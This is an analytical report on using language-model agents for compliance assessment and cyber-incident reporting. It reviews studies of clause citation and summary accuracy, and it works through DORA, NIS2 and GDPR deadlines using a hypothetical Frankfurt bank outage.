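Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's score on the ISO standard but made no real difference to the score of Claude, which seems to have learned the standard in training. In most of its errors without retrieval, GPT-5.1 named the wrong control from the right family. These controls have real clause numbers, so checking that a number exists would not catch the errors.

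The ENISA results are more worrying. ENISA published the guidance in June 2025, probably too late for either model's training data. Without retrieval, neither model identified a single clause correctly, but both still wrote recommendations for the wrong clauses. With retrieval, the search included the right clause among the five candidates for 59 of the 93 risks, but GPT-5.1 chose it only 31 times and Claude 33 times. A better search would therefore solve only part of the problem. Newer models may have been trained on this guidance, but a company will most want help with rules published too recently to be in the training data.

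The models' confidence ratings give little warning of errors. Median confidence was 9 out of 10 in all four set-ups, and GPT-5.1 rated its confidence at 7 or more on 49 errors when working from memory and on 18 with retrieval. The quality of the advice also doesn't show whether the model has named the right control. A second expert rated the recommendations for the ISO standard at 4.45 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.55 with it, although 32 of the 120 outputs in that expert's sample named the wrong ISO control.

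Mariyanayagam ran each set-up once and scored it against one expert's answers. A second expert agreed with the automatic scoring on all 120 ISO results, but checked only whether each clause matched the answer key, not whether the key was right. Each risk also had only one correct clause per framework. Real controls usually map to several clauses, and this design couldn't show how many an agent would miss.

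### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

In the same experiment, the models also judged whether the company met each requirement, rating it as not covered, partly covered or fully covered. Each group had 31 risks. Mariyanayagam reports 98.9% accuracy for GPT-5.1 with retrieval under a relaxed score, which accepts "partly" where the right answer is "fully". GPT-5.1 never answered "fully" in that set-up, and its exact score was 65.6%. The uncovered risks were also easy to classify because they came with no description of any measures.

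GPT-5.1 with retrieval did not present partial coverage as full, which should reassure an auditor. However, it marked 31 requirements that the company already met as needing more work.

*CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) uses real audit material: 45 documents from one company and 240 questions that compliance analysts had already answered with "pass" or "fail". For each question, a search fetched passages from the documents, and a model answered "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence". The five models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, all old by now. Without further guidance, GPT-4 found at most 30% of the non-compliant controls. Worked examples in the prompt raised this to 55% in the set-up with the best overall score.

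Roman and colleagues' headline figures, a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 78%, count every "no evidence" answer as non-compliant. The published percentages fit 183 scored questions, not 240. In 75 of these, the company was non-compliant or the evidence was missing. GPT-4 categorized 44 of the 75 correctly and confused the two categories in another 20, so merging the categories made 64 answers correct. It marked the remaining 11 as compliant. GPT-4 also flagged 25 controls that were in order.

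Counting a requirement as failed when the agent finds no evidence is a sensible default in an audit, where the company has to prove its case. But it hides whether the company lacks the evidence or the agent failed to find it. When Roman and colleagues split the documents into 200-character pieces, the search found usable material for only about 22% of the questions, when the actual figure was 80%. An agent with a search this poor would have wrongly attributed most of that difference to the company.

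The worked examples also carry a risk. Roman and colleagues used them to teach the models the analysts' view that some controls passed because the company's cloud provider met them. The models had marked these controls as failures. The analysts' view can be right, but the provider's compliance may cover only part of a requirement. For example, a cloud provider can lock its data centre, while its customer still decides who may log in. A model that learns to accept the provider's compliance too readily will report partial coverage as full.

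The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the examples after studying the models' errors and held out no questions for testing. They also did not measure whether the analysts agreed with each other. They report a 60% cut in reviewers' effort, but this figure comes from one deployment at a Big Four accounting firm, and PwC, one of the Big Four, helped fund the research.

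### Citing the clause behind each judgment

When an agent cites an exact clause, a reviewer can open the text and compare it with the evidence. This exposes invented clauses and makes wrongly cited ones easier to spot. It can't reveal requirements the agent left out, and a correct citation may still support only part of the claim.

Citations also make people trust a system before anyone has measured its accuracy. *Design and Evaluation of a Sovereign Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Knowledge Retrieval* (Raherisoanjato, 2026) describes a prototype that links its answers to labelled passages. A panel of compliance consultants considered the citations central to building trust in real work. The project included no performance benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the citations were correct.

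A cited passage may even have played no part in the judgment it appears to support. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that scores texts from 0 to 1 against 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international documents. The software splits these documents into 847 passages, but the model scores every text using the same summary of only three, which the software picked by searching for "the key points of this document". If the score is low, the system then retrieves three passages similar to the text, and the model uses them to produce a compliance label that lists its sources. The system retrieves these passages after the score is set, though a reader would naturally assume that the score was based on them.

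The agent classified all 15 test texts correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model wrote the texts as statements by invented governments, and the researchers labelled them without an independent annotator. One non-compliant text announces a total embargo on medicine exports, including essential medicines for civilians. Every non-compliant text scored 0.05 or less and every compliant one 0.90 or more, so the test contained no borderline cases. Even setting these problems aside, a perfect score on 15 texts is compatible with a true accuracy of 80%. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge these limits and add that the model may have recognised such blunt violations without the documents. They scored only whether a text was compliant, so the result doesn't show whether the agent can find the right clause.

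### Turning requirements into fixed rules

Researchers have also applied policy as code to legal judgments, so that the model only has to answer small factual questions. In Kim and colleagues' system, GPT-5 translates each provision into code with separate conditions for whether the provision applies and whether someone has complied with it. The code can also record effects on other provisions, such as exceptions. A second prompt scores the code and suggests corrections, by default for up to ten rounds. For each case, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers questions about who did what, when and where, and the code combines the answers.

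In one case, a Korean agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. A language model that judged the case directly found the agency compliant because the details had been published. The program checked whether the agency had disclosed them in June 2020, found that it had not, and correctly reported a violation.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on existing sets of cases about the EU AI Act and the GDPR, and on 406 decisions by the Korean regulator. Its F1 scores were 90.7, 61.2 and 55.3, against 87.6, 57.8 and 43.0 for the best rival method on each. On the Korean cases, the system found 80% of violations, but its F1 score implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of its alarms were false. The Korean labels are better than in most of this research because they come from the regulator's rulings, but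 the case descriptions are GPT-5 summaries, which may leave out the confusing details of a real file.

The gain is large for a small model but slight compared with a strong one. On tests of US telemarketing rules and federal tax law, Kim and colleagues' system beat the best general-purpose model by 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points, which is about as much as the systems' results varied between repeated runs.

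Rules of this type require checking each mandatory element and date, which directly addresses partial coverage. They don't guarantee that the code means what the law means, so a lawyer still has to compare the two. Kim and colleagues state that their correction loop can't certify this match, and their results suggest why that matters. When they allowed 14 rounds instead of ten, the F1 score on the Korean cases fell by 16 points, even though the system always keeps the version that its own checker rates highest.

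Someone also has to decide what the program does when the file lacks a fact it needs. Kim and colleagues' system finds no violation in that case, because the burden of proof is on the accuser. Roman and colleagues chose the opposite rule. A regulator bringing a case needs the first rule, but a company that used it to prepare for an audit would pass controls for which it had no evidence. It's safer for the agent to report "not shown" as a separate result and let a person decide.

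Atri's clause-sorting system uses simpler fixed rules and no large language model. A small text-comparison model scores each clause, and two fixed thresholds on that score determine which clauses are uncertain and go to a person. The same clause always gets the same score, so an auditor can repeat the analysis years later and get the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

The version that finds nearly all the positives exceeded the 2% cap on automatic errors. It made no such errors on the data used for tuning, but its error rate on new data was 3.18%. Deciding every clause automatically would have produced an error rate of 3.02%, so sending the uncertain 3.4% to people brought no improvement. The other version stayed under the cap, at 1.15%, but found only 20% of the positives.

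The version that finds nearly all the positive clauses had a precision of 17%, so about five in six of the clauses it marked as positive were wrong. Atri uses "positive" both for clauses that prove compliance and for clauses that pose a risk, and how serious the errors are depends on which meaning applies. If the software is looking for risks, the errors are false alarms that a person can clear, but if it is looking for proof of compliance, most of the clauses it gives an auditor as proof don't show compliance.

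## Deciding whether an incident must be reported, and by when

After an incident, the agent has to work out which laws apply, whether the incident is serious enough to report under each one, and when each report is due. Citing the wrong clause at this stage can make the company miss a legal deadline on the first day, whereas the company may have weeks to find the same mistake in an audit file.

### The main duties in late 2026

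A financial firm in the EU and its suppliers will mostly deal with DORA, NIS2 and the GDPR. The EU also imposes narrower duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices, through the Cyber Resilience Act, and on providers of high-risk AI systems, through Article 73 of the AI Act. In the United States, listed companies disclose important events on Form 8-K, filed with the SEC, the securities regulator. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, will add a reporting duty for companies in critical infrastructure.

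| Duty | What starts the clock | First limit | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 19 | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Intermediate report within 72 hours of submitting the initial notification; final report within one month of the latest intermediate report | Financial supervisor |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours (early warning) | Notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report within one month of the notification | National cyber response team (CSIRT) or other NIS2 authority |
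| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Missing information in phases | Data protection authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability, or of a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours (early warning) | Notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or one month after the notification (incident) | CSIRT and ENISA |
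| AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Complete report, if the first was incomplete | Market surveillance authority |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days | Amendment when missing information becomes available | SEC and the public |
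| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Supplemental reports | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |

The DORA limits come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025). The CIRCIA limits come from the planned rule, as summarised in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September. Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

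The GDPR limit is still 72 hours, but the Commission has proposed extending it to 96 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The EU's data protection authorities supported the longer limit in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that this position includes the 96-hour limit and would require reporting only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to people.

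The Council and the Commission disagree about where companies should report. The Commission wanted ENISA to run a single platform on which a company could report an incident under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act in one filing. ENISA would have piloted the platform first, according to LexBlog (2025). The Council prefers a national entry point in each member state, with an EU-level information point, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its position, which Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) still listed as pending on 24 November.

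An agent that searches for the GDPR deadline will find many recent pages about the proposed 96-hour deadline. If it misses the word "proposed", it will plan a notification that may arrive a day late. If it also applies the proposed threshold, it will advise the company not to report some breaches that current law requires it to report.

### Classifying an incident under DORA

DORA requires a report only for a major incident. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772 sets out the test, which a firm can apply in five steps:

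1. Confirm that there is an ICT-related incident, which is an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems and harms its data or services.
2. Check whether the incident affected critical services. These include systems that support a critical or important function and financial services that need a licence. A successful malicious intrusion into the firm's systems also meets this condition.
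3. If an intruder gained access that may lead to data losses, classify the incident as major. No other threshold is necessary.
4. Otherwise, compare the incident with the six thresholds below. It is major if it meets at least two.
5. If it isn't major on its own, look for earlier incidents with the same apparent root cause. Two or more within six months count as one major incident if they pass the test together.

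| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart of special relevance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, probable failure to meet regulatory requirements, or probable loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
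| Duration and downtime | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a service supporting a critical function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data losses | Harm to data that impairs the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

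Most of the thresholds are numbers, so a program can apply them once it has the right figures. The reputation criterion requires judgement, because someone has to predict whether clients will leave or the press will take an interest, but in practice it rarely decides the matter alone. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) coordinate the national supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), which covers the first year of reporting under DORA, found that firms classified the vast majority of incidents as major because of downtime or the number of clients and transactions affected, and cited reputation in about 16% of cases.

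The deadline for the initial notification depends on when the firm became aware of the incident and when it classified it as major. If the firm classifies the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the notification is due four hours after classification or 24 hours after awareness, whichever comes first. If classification takes longer, the notification is due four hours after classification. A firm that classifies an incident after 23 hours therefore has one hour left to notify, while a firm that takes 25 hours has four. An agent that always applies the 24-hour limit would give the slower firm a deadline that has already passed.

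The notification deadline runs from "the classification", but the regulation doesn't specify who makes it. Suppose an agent marks an incident as major at 11:00 and the incident manager agrees at 15:00. The firm will count from 15:00, but a supervisor who sees the agent's entry in the log could argue for 11:00, which would make the notification due at 15:00. The firm should decide in advance whose decision counts as the classification and make sure that person sees the agent's proposal quickly.

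### One outage, several deadlines

At 08:40 on Monday 7 December 2026, a supplier to a hypothetical bank in Frankfurt installs a faulty update in the software behind the bank's online transfers, and transfers stop working. The supplier manages computer systems for other companies, which brings it under NIS2. It recognises a significant incident at 08:50, and the bank becomes aware of the problem at 09:00.

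After 10:40 the service has been down for more than two hours, which meets one DORA threshold. At 15:00 the bank finds that the outage has affected 31,000 of the 240,000 clients who use online transfers, or about 13%. That meets a second threshold, and the incident manager classifies the incident as major. The bank submits its initial notification at 18:30.

Meanwhile, at 17:00, the supplier tells the bank that the update also showed some clients other people's account statements. This is a personal data breach, and the bank's GDPR clock starts when it learns of it. The bank and the supplier now have these deadlines:

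| Due | Who | Report | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 19:00 | Bank | DORA initial notification | Classification, Monday 15:00 |
| Tuesday 08:50 | Supplier | NIS2 early warning | Awareness, Monday 08:50 |
| Thursday 08:50 | Supplier | NIS2 notification | Awareness, Monday 08:50 |
| Thursday 17:00 | Bank | GDPR notification | Awareness of the breach, Monday 17:00 |
| Thursday 18:30 | Bank | DORA intermediate report | Submission of the initial notification, Monday 18:30 |
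| Friday 8 January | Supplier | NIS2 final report | Notification sent on Tuesday 8 December |
| Monday 11 January, noon | Bank | DORA final report | Intermediate report sent on Thursday 10 December |

The last date depends on a weekend rule. One month after 10 December is Sunday 10 January, and DORA's rules allow a firm to submit by noon on the next working day. Banks can use this extension only for the final report. The payment firm from the earlier sections could normally use it for all three reports, unless it counts as an essential or important entity under NIS2 or its supervisor has ruled the extension out. An agent that learned the rule from one type of firm may misapply it to another.

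The deadline for the final report can also move. The bank must send an updated intermediate report when it recovers its regular activities, and the month then runs from the latest update. In this example, the bank recovers on Thursday, before it sends the intermediate report, so one intermediate report is enough.

If the bank can't meet a deadline, it must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why. A bank whose agent has calculated the wrong deadline can't do this, because it doesn't know it is about to be late.

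### Filing under the wrong law

The bank does not send a NIS2 notification, even though NIS2 lists banking among its most critical sectors. Under Article 4 of NIS2, an EU law for a particular sector applies instead if its requirements are at least equivalent in effect, and Article 1(2) of DORA identifies DORA as such a law for financial firms. The European Commission therefore set DORA's time limits to be at least equivalent to those of NIS2.

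Member states may still require financial firms to send their DORA reports to the NIS2 authorities as well, and a non-financial company in the same group may have its own NIS2 duty. DORA doesn't replace the GDPR, so the bank has to notify the data protection authority separately.

An agent could easily choose NIS2 by checking whether the law covers banks, finding banking in the annex, and going straight to the reporting duties in Article 23. It would then send an early warning to the cyber response team by 09:00 on Tuesday, but the financial supervisor would still have no report 14 hours after the DORA deadline. Every passage the agent cites is genuine, and a reviewer who checks only those passages won't find the mistake, because the exception is in a different article and partly in a different law.

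The supplier's agent could make the reverse mistake, applying DORA's thresholds and reporting to the financial supervisor because the outage hit a bank. The supplier isn't a financial firm, so its own duty is to report under NIS2. DORA makes the confusion more likely by letting suppliers file joint reports for affected banks, but such a report doesn't fulfil the supplier's NIS2 duty.

To avoid both mistakes, the firm can determine which laws apply to each of its legal entities before any incident. The agent can then look up the answer instead of researching it after the reporting period has started.

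### How the decision goes wrong

Even if the agent applies the right law, it can count from the wrong event. Five of the seven duties have a 72-hour limit, but the limits don't all start from the same event. The bank submitted its initial notification at 18:30, so its intermediate report is due 72 hours after that. If the agent counts from the notification's 19:00 deadline instead, it will set the report's deadline half an hour too late. If it counts from 09:00, when the bank became aware of the incident, it will set the deadline nine and a half hours too early, which breaks no rule but leaves the bank less time to investigate.

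The error can be far larger. In Kim and colleagues' case of the late breach notice, GPT-5 got the starting date wrong by four months. A reviewer can catch such errors if the agent shows the starting event, its time and the supporting log entry next to each deadline.

Time zones cause smaller errors that are harder to notice. Servers often keep their logs in UTC, which is one hour behind Frankfurt in winter and two in summer. Suppose someone in Frankfurt records a winter classification time as "15:00" without a time zone. If the agent reads it as UTC, it will set the deadline at 19:00 UTC, which is 20:00 in Frankfurt. If it then prints "19:00" without a time zone, the reviewer will see the correct local deadline, but an automatic reminder will arrive an hour late. Clock changes can also cause errors. A bank that became aware of an incident at 09:00 on Saturday 24 October 2026 reached its 24-hour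 limit at 08:00 on Sunday, because the clocks went back overnight.

Missing impact data can change the classification. At 11:00 the Frankfurt bank knows that the service has been down for more than two hours, but nobody has counted the affected clients, so that field is empty. If the agent's software converts the empty field to zero, the incident meets only one threshold and the agent marks it as not major. DORA's classification rules require an estimate from comparable periods when the actual number isn't available. If data from earlier Mondays suggest that the outage has affected about 9% of clients by 11:00, that is below the client threshold but close enough to check again within the hour. A recorded zero would not prompt that check. The software should distinguish "unknown" from "zero", and an agent that lacks a figure should leave the classification open.

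In the ESAs' data, firms reported no direct or indirect costs for almost 40% of major incidents, and costs under €1,000 for about another 10%. They left the field empty in a further 15% of reports. The ESAs suspect that some of these entries are wrong, because staff time spent handling an incident counts as a cost. An agent that uses a firm's past reports as a model could repeat such errors.

Over-reporting seems the safer error under NIS2 and DORA, but an unnecessary Form 8-K can alarm investors and customers because it is public. Kovrr's *DORA, NIS2 and the Four-Hour Clock Reshaping GRC* (2026), a blog post by a seller of cyber-risk software, claims that over-reporting in good faith carries no penalty and advises companies to start the process when in doubt. NIS2 partly supports this, since under Article 23 notifying an authority doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. DORA's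 form also lets companies reclassify an incident as non-major.

False alerts can also outnumber real ones, because major incidents are rare. Suppose a large bank handles 400 incidents a year, of which two are major. An agent that recognises both and wrongly marks 3% of the others as major will raise about 14 alerts, 12 of them false. A person can easily dismiss 12 false alerts a year. If the agent filed reports without review, the supervisor would receive six false notifications for every real one and might take later ones less seriously.

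Under-reporting is more dangerous because it leaves no document for a reviewer to read. An agent that handles each ticket separately may close two 90-minute outages because each is below the threshold. If they had the same cause and happened within six months of each other, they may together count as one major incident. To find such cases, someone has to review closed incidents as a group, and DORA's rules require most firms to do this every month.

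### A wrong deadline from a plausible page

An agent that looks up deadlines with a web search can also repeat a mistake from a page it finds. The ESAs describe one initial notification, due within four hours of classification and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's regulation sets the same limits. Kovrr, however, lists four hours for an initial notification and "then twenty-four hours for an initial report", followed by the intermediate and final reports. The 24-hour limit actually applies to the initial notification, and there is no separate initial report.

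The difference matters when classification takes most of the first day. Suppose the Frankfurt bank had classified the incident at 07:00 on Tuesday, 22 hours after becoming aware of it. Under the regulation, the initial notification would be due at 09:00. An agent that follows Kovrr's version would allow four hours from classification and set the deadline at 11:00, two hours too late. It might also include few details in the first notification and save the rest for a second report that doesn't exist.

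Retrieval makes this error more convincing. Kovrr's post gives all the numbers in one sentence, so a search for DORA deadlines should find it. The post dates from August 2026, so a search that favours recent pages would rank it above the ESAs' report from June and the regulation from 2025. If the agent quoted the post accurately and linked to it, a grounding check would pass, because the source supports the statement.

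Lawyers' summaries can be imprecise too. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the SEC limit as "4 days", while Form 8-K allows four business days. If a company decides on a Friday that an incident is material, the first reading sets the deadline on Tuesday and the second on Thursday. This error is harmless because the company would report early, but an agent that read a limit in calendar days as business days could make the company miss its deadline.

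Reporting deadlines rarely change, so an agent doesn't need to search for them during an incident. A lawyer can copy the limits from the official texts into a fixed table, and a program can calculate the due times. The agent then only has to supply the time of each event, which a person can check against the logs. Someone must update the table when the law changes, for example if the EU adopts the 96-hour limit.

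### The data before agents

Agents' mistakes should be compared with the quality of the reports firms already file. The ESAs analysed 3,383 major incidents from 2025. They excluded about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, or roughly 600, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. Some of these firms may have been late, but others may still have had time, since the one-month limit for the final report restarts with every updated intermediate report.

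The ESAs accepted about 93% of submissions after basic checks, but some of the accepted data were still unusable. For example, some firms had entered dates in the field for money recovered after an incident. The checks covered key data problems but not everything a program could test under the reporting rules.

The ESAs report that one entity raised the incident count for market transparency infrastructure, which includes the firms that collect data on trades, by applying the classification criteria differently for a long time. An agent could easily cause the same problem, because if it misreads a threshold, it will probably do so in every incident until someone notices. Several firms that use the same product could also make the same mistake at once.

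The ESAs also suspect that firms under-reported payment-related incidents, possibly because they did not tick every category that applied. They attribute the differences in reporting practice to the rules being new, and do not attribute any of these problems to AI. The report suggests that an agent trained or prompted with past filings will learn from flawed examples, but it is not evidence that agents file bad notifications.

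The report doesn't give the number of late notifications or wrongly classified incidents, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would do better or worse than people. A single firm will struggle to find out from its own experience because major incidents are rare. The ESAs count 0.18 per financial firm in 2025, or about one every five or six years, and 0.57 per bank, or about one every two years. At that rate, a bank would need about 35 years to test its agent on twenty real incidents.

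## Writing the incident notification

Once the incident manager classifies an outage as major, the bank has at most four hours to send the first notification. Nobody will have all the facts by then, so EU law lets the bank report in stages. DORA's initial notification covers when the bank detected and classified the incident, what happened, which classification criteria the incident met, and whether it started at a supplier. The bank gives the number of affected clients and the downtime in the intermediate report, and the root cause in the final one. A NIS2 early warning can be even shorter, since it mainly has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

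The GDPR requires more in the first notification, including the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the measures taken. But if a company can't provide all of this at once, Article 33(4) lets it report what it knows and send the rest without undue delay.

When figures are missing, DORA requires estimates, whose basis the bank can explain. A detail invented without any basis is an error even if it later turns out to be true, because the supervisor may act on it at once. For example, if the notification rules out an attack, the supervisor may decide not to warn other banks.

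### The same notification, written twice

At 18:30 on Monday 7 December, the Frankfurt bank from the previous section is about to notify its supervisor. Its transfers are still down. Suppose the agent writes this:

> At 08:40 on 7 December, a faulty supplier update made our online transfer service unavailable. The outage has affected 31,000 clients, all in Germany. There was no malicious activity. The supplier has withdrawn the update, and we expect to restore the service tonight. A small number of clients briefly saw other clients' account statements, and we have informed them.

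The text reads well, but only the start time is reliable. The bank counted 31,000 clients at 15:00, and the outage has continued since then. Nobody has checked which countries the clients live in or whether an attacker tampered with the update. The supplier has said it is preparing to withdraw the update, but the agent reported the withdrawal as complete. "Tonight", "a small number", "briefly" and the message to clients have no source.

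The second version gives the status of each field. "Confirmed" means someone at the bank has checked a record, and "estimated" means the entry has a stated basis but may change. All times are Frankfurt time.

| Field | Entry | Status | Source and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the outage | 08:40 | Confirmed | Transfer system log, checked at 09:15 |
| Classification as major | 15:00 | Confirmed | Incident manager's entry, 15:00 |
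| Clients affected by 15:00 | 31,000 of 240,000 | Confirmed | Count of clients with failed transfers, 15:00 |
| Clients affected by 18:30 | About 38,000 | Estimated | Earlier count plus usual Monday traffic, 18:10 |
| Cause | Faulty supplier update | Estimated | Supplier's statement, 17:00; the bank has not verified it |
| Malicious activity | None given | Unknown | Security team began its log review at 16:30 |
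| Affected clients in other countries | None given | Unknown | Bank requested the client list at 17:40 |
| Clients whose statements others saw | None given | Unknown | Supplier reported the exposure at 17:00 without a number |
| Expected recovery | None given | Unknown | Supplier could give no time at 18:05 |

The supervisor learns less from this version about how the incident might end, but can see which facts are safe to act on. The bank also has a list of what it still needs to find out. DORA's form has no status column at this stage, so the bank would put these labels in the free-text description. The intermediate report has fields for stating whether the client and downtime figures are actual or estimated.

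### What goes wrong in drafts

In May 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, described an experiment in writing reports with language models. Its incident response team had found that models given raw notes produced polished reports that often contained significant inaccuracies. The team traced the problems to four kinds of inconsistency:

- Sources: a model may consult different websites each time, so the underlying facts change.
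- Conclusions: from the same data, a model may recommend a company-wide password reset in one run and a targeted reset in the next.
- Format: the headings and structure vary between runs.
- Context: in a long session, a model may lose its early instructions or mix up material from unrelated tasks.

Content carried over from another report could be especially harmful in a notification. When the team edited several sample reports in one session, content from one report appeared in another, even after the team had deleted the first report's notes from the project's reference files. A bank's agent could similarly put the client count from last month's outage into today's notification. The number would be real and in the right range, so a reviewer would have little reason to doubt it.

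The team tested its remedies on reports about tabletop exercises, in which a company's staff talk through a fictitious attack. It used one prompt to organise the discussion notes, another to improve the recommendations and a third to write the summary. The team predicted that this would halve drafting time, even with the time needed to edit the text and write about a tenth of it by hand. A peer reviewer, a professional editor and a manager reviewed a sample report without knowing that a model had written it. They noticed no drop in writing quality, and the peer reviewer found far fewer typos than usual.

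That review is weak evidence of accuracy because it covered one sample report and assessed how well it was written, so a false statement could have passed. Cisco Talos also tried a separate prompt for proofreading, which succeeded less than half the time. It found spelling mistakes but reported grammar errors that didn't exist and missed real ones, and its results changed between runs on the same text. If a model can't reliably find grammar errors, a bank shouldn't rely on the same kind of prompt to find a wrong date. The team's preferred model in late 2025 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

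The choice of report matters even more than the choice of model. The team picked tabletop reports because their authors can check them at a glance, whereas forensic reports contain timestamps, file paths and other details that are hard to verify by hand. An incident notification depends on such details. The predicted time saving probably won't carry over either, because the bank spends most of its effort in the first four hours finding out what happened, and filling in ten fields takes little time.

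Unlike Cisco Talos, an earlier study at Google published a count of factual errors. For *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including malware infections, phishing and exposed passwords. They gave the investigators' notes to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote a short summary of each incident. Fifteen Google security analysts then read the case files and compared the model's summaries with those staff had written at the time.

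In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. The large difference was in factual errors, which they reported for the model's summary in 42% of comparisons and for the human summary in 4%. Both kinds of summary often omitted details. The analysts reported missing details in the model's summary in 35% of comparisons, but in 41% they praised it for including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

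Some errors were technical, such as a claim that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had run. Others described work that nobody had recorded. One summary stated that the team was working with a manufacturer, and another that a project's owner was improving security. A regulator would conclude from such sentences that these measures were already under way, and so might ask for less.

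The percentages are only a rough guide to how many summaries were wrong. Analysts saw each summary about four times on average, so one bad summary could count several times. They explained their preferences in their own words and may have left out errors they considered minor. The prompt asked for two or three sentences without dates or technical terms, which probably caused some of the omissions. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also much less capable than current models.

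In another part of the study, analysts edited 75 drafts written by the model. They had to correct at least one fact in 59% of them and typically changed about a quarter of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but with so few summaries the difference could be due to chance. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons.

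This result supports having a person edit the draft, but part of the advantage may come from the working conditions. Staff wrote the original summaries during real incidents, while the editors worked in an experiment and may have been under less pressure. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment. Kramer and colleagues also did not measure how many factual errors remained after editing, which matters most for a notification.

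One analyst valued writing summaries because it helped verify that the investigation had answered all its original questions. Someone who edits a finished draft instead may not notice that a question is still open.

### Tying the draft to evidence

One way to reduce factual errors is to give the model a short list of facts in place of the whole case file, then compare its text with that list. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, built a system that does this for cyberattacks. A separate defence program monitors a network, estimates how far an attack has progressed and chooses a countermeasure. DeepFaith turns that program's output into a report in four steps:

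1. An ordinary program converts the output into text fields for the stage of the attack, the main events, their times and the reason for the countermeasure.
2. A prompt gives the model these fields and tells it to avoid unsupported claims.
3. The model writes the report, with more cautious wording where the defence program is less certain.
4. A checker splits the report into single claims and calculates what share of them match the fields. If the share is below 80%, the model writes the report again.

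Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, was used to write reports on simulated attacks on a test network. With a plain prompt, 32% of the claims had no support in the evidence. Asking the model to reason step by step first reduced this to 25%, and DeepFaith reduced it to 8%. The share of events with times that matched the evidence rose from 60% with the plain prompt to 88% with DeepFaith.

Most of the improvement came before the final check. Without that check, 14% of claims were unsupported. The method also mattered more than the model's size. With DeepFaith, a model with 3 billion parameters left 16% of claims unsupported, half the rate of the larger model with a plain prompt.

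An 8% error rate is still high for a legal document. With ten independent claims, there would be about a 43% chance that all of them were supported. The threshold is also too lenient, because a report can pass when one claim in five is unsupported. In the researchers' example, a report passed with a score of 83%. A bank should require support for every claim and send any exception to a person.

Even a perfect score would show only that the report matches the defence program's output. In the same example, the program estimated a 78% chance that the attacker was moving from one computer to another. If that estimate was wrong, a report that repeated it would still count as fully supported. The measurements also call for some caution, because Phan and colleagues report that 28% of claims were unsupported when they used fixed templates, even though templates copy their content directly from the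 evidence. They don't explain how this fits with their finding that templates produced invented events only 5.2% of the time.

The same templates left out important evidence 22.5% of the time. Accepting omissions to avoid false statements may be a poor choice for a security team's report, but it suits a first notification better, because the bank can add a missing fact in the next report, whereas a false one may already have misled the supervisor.

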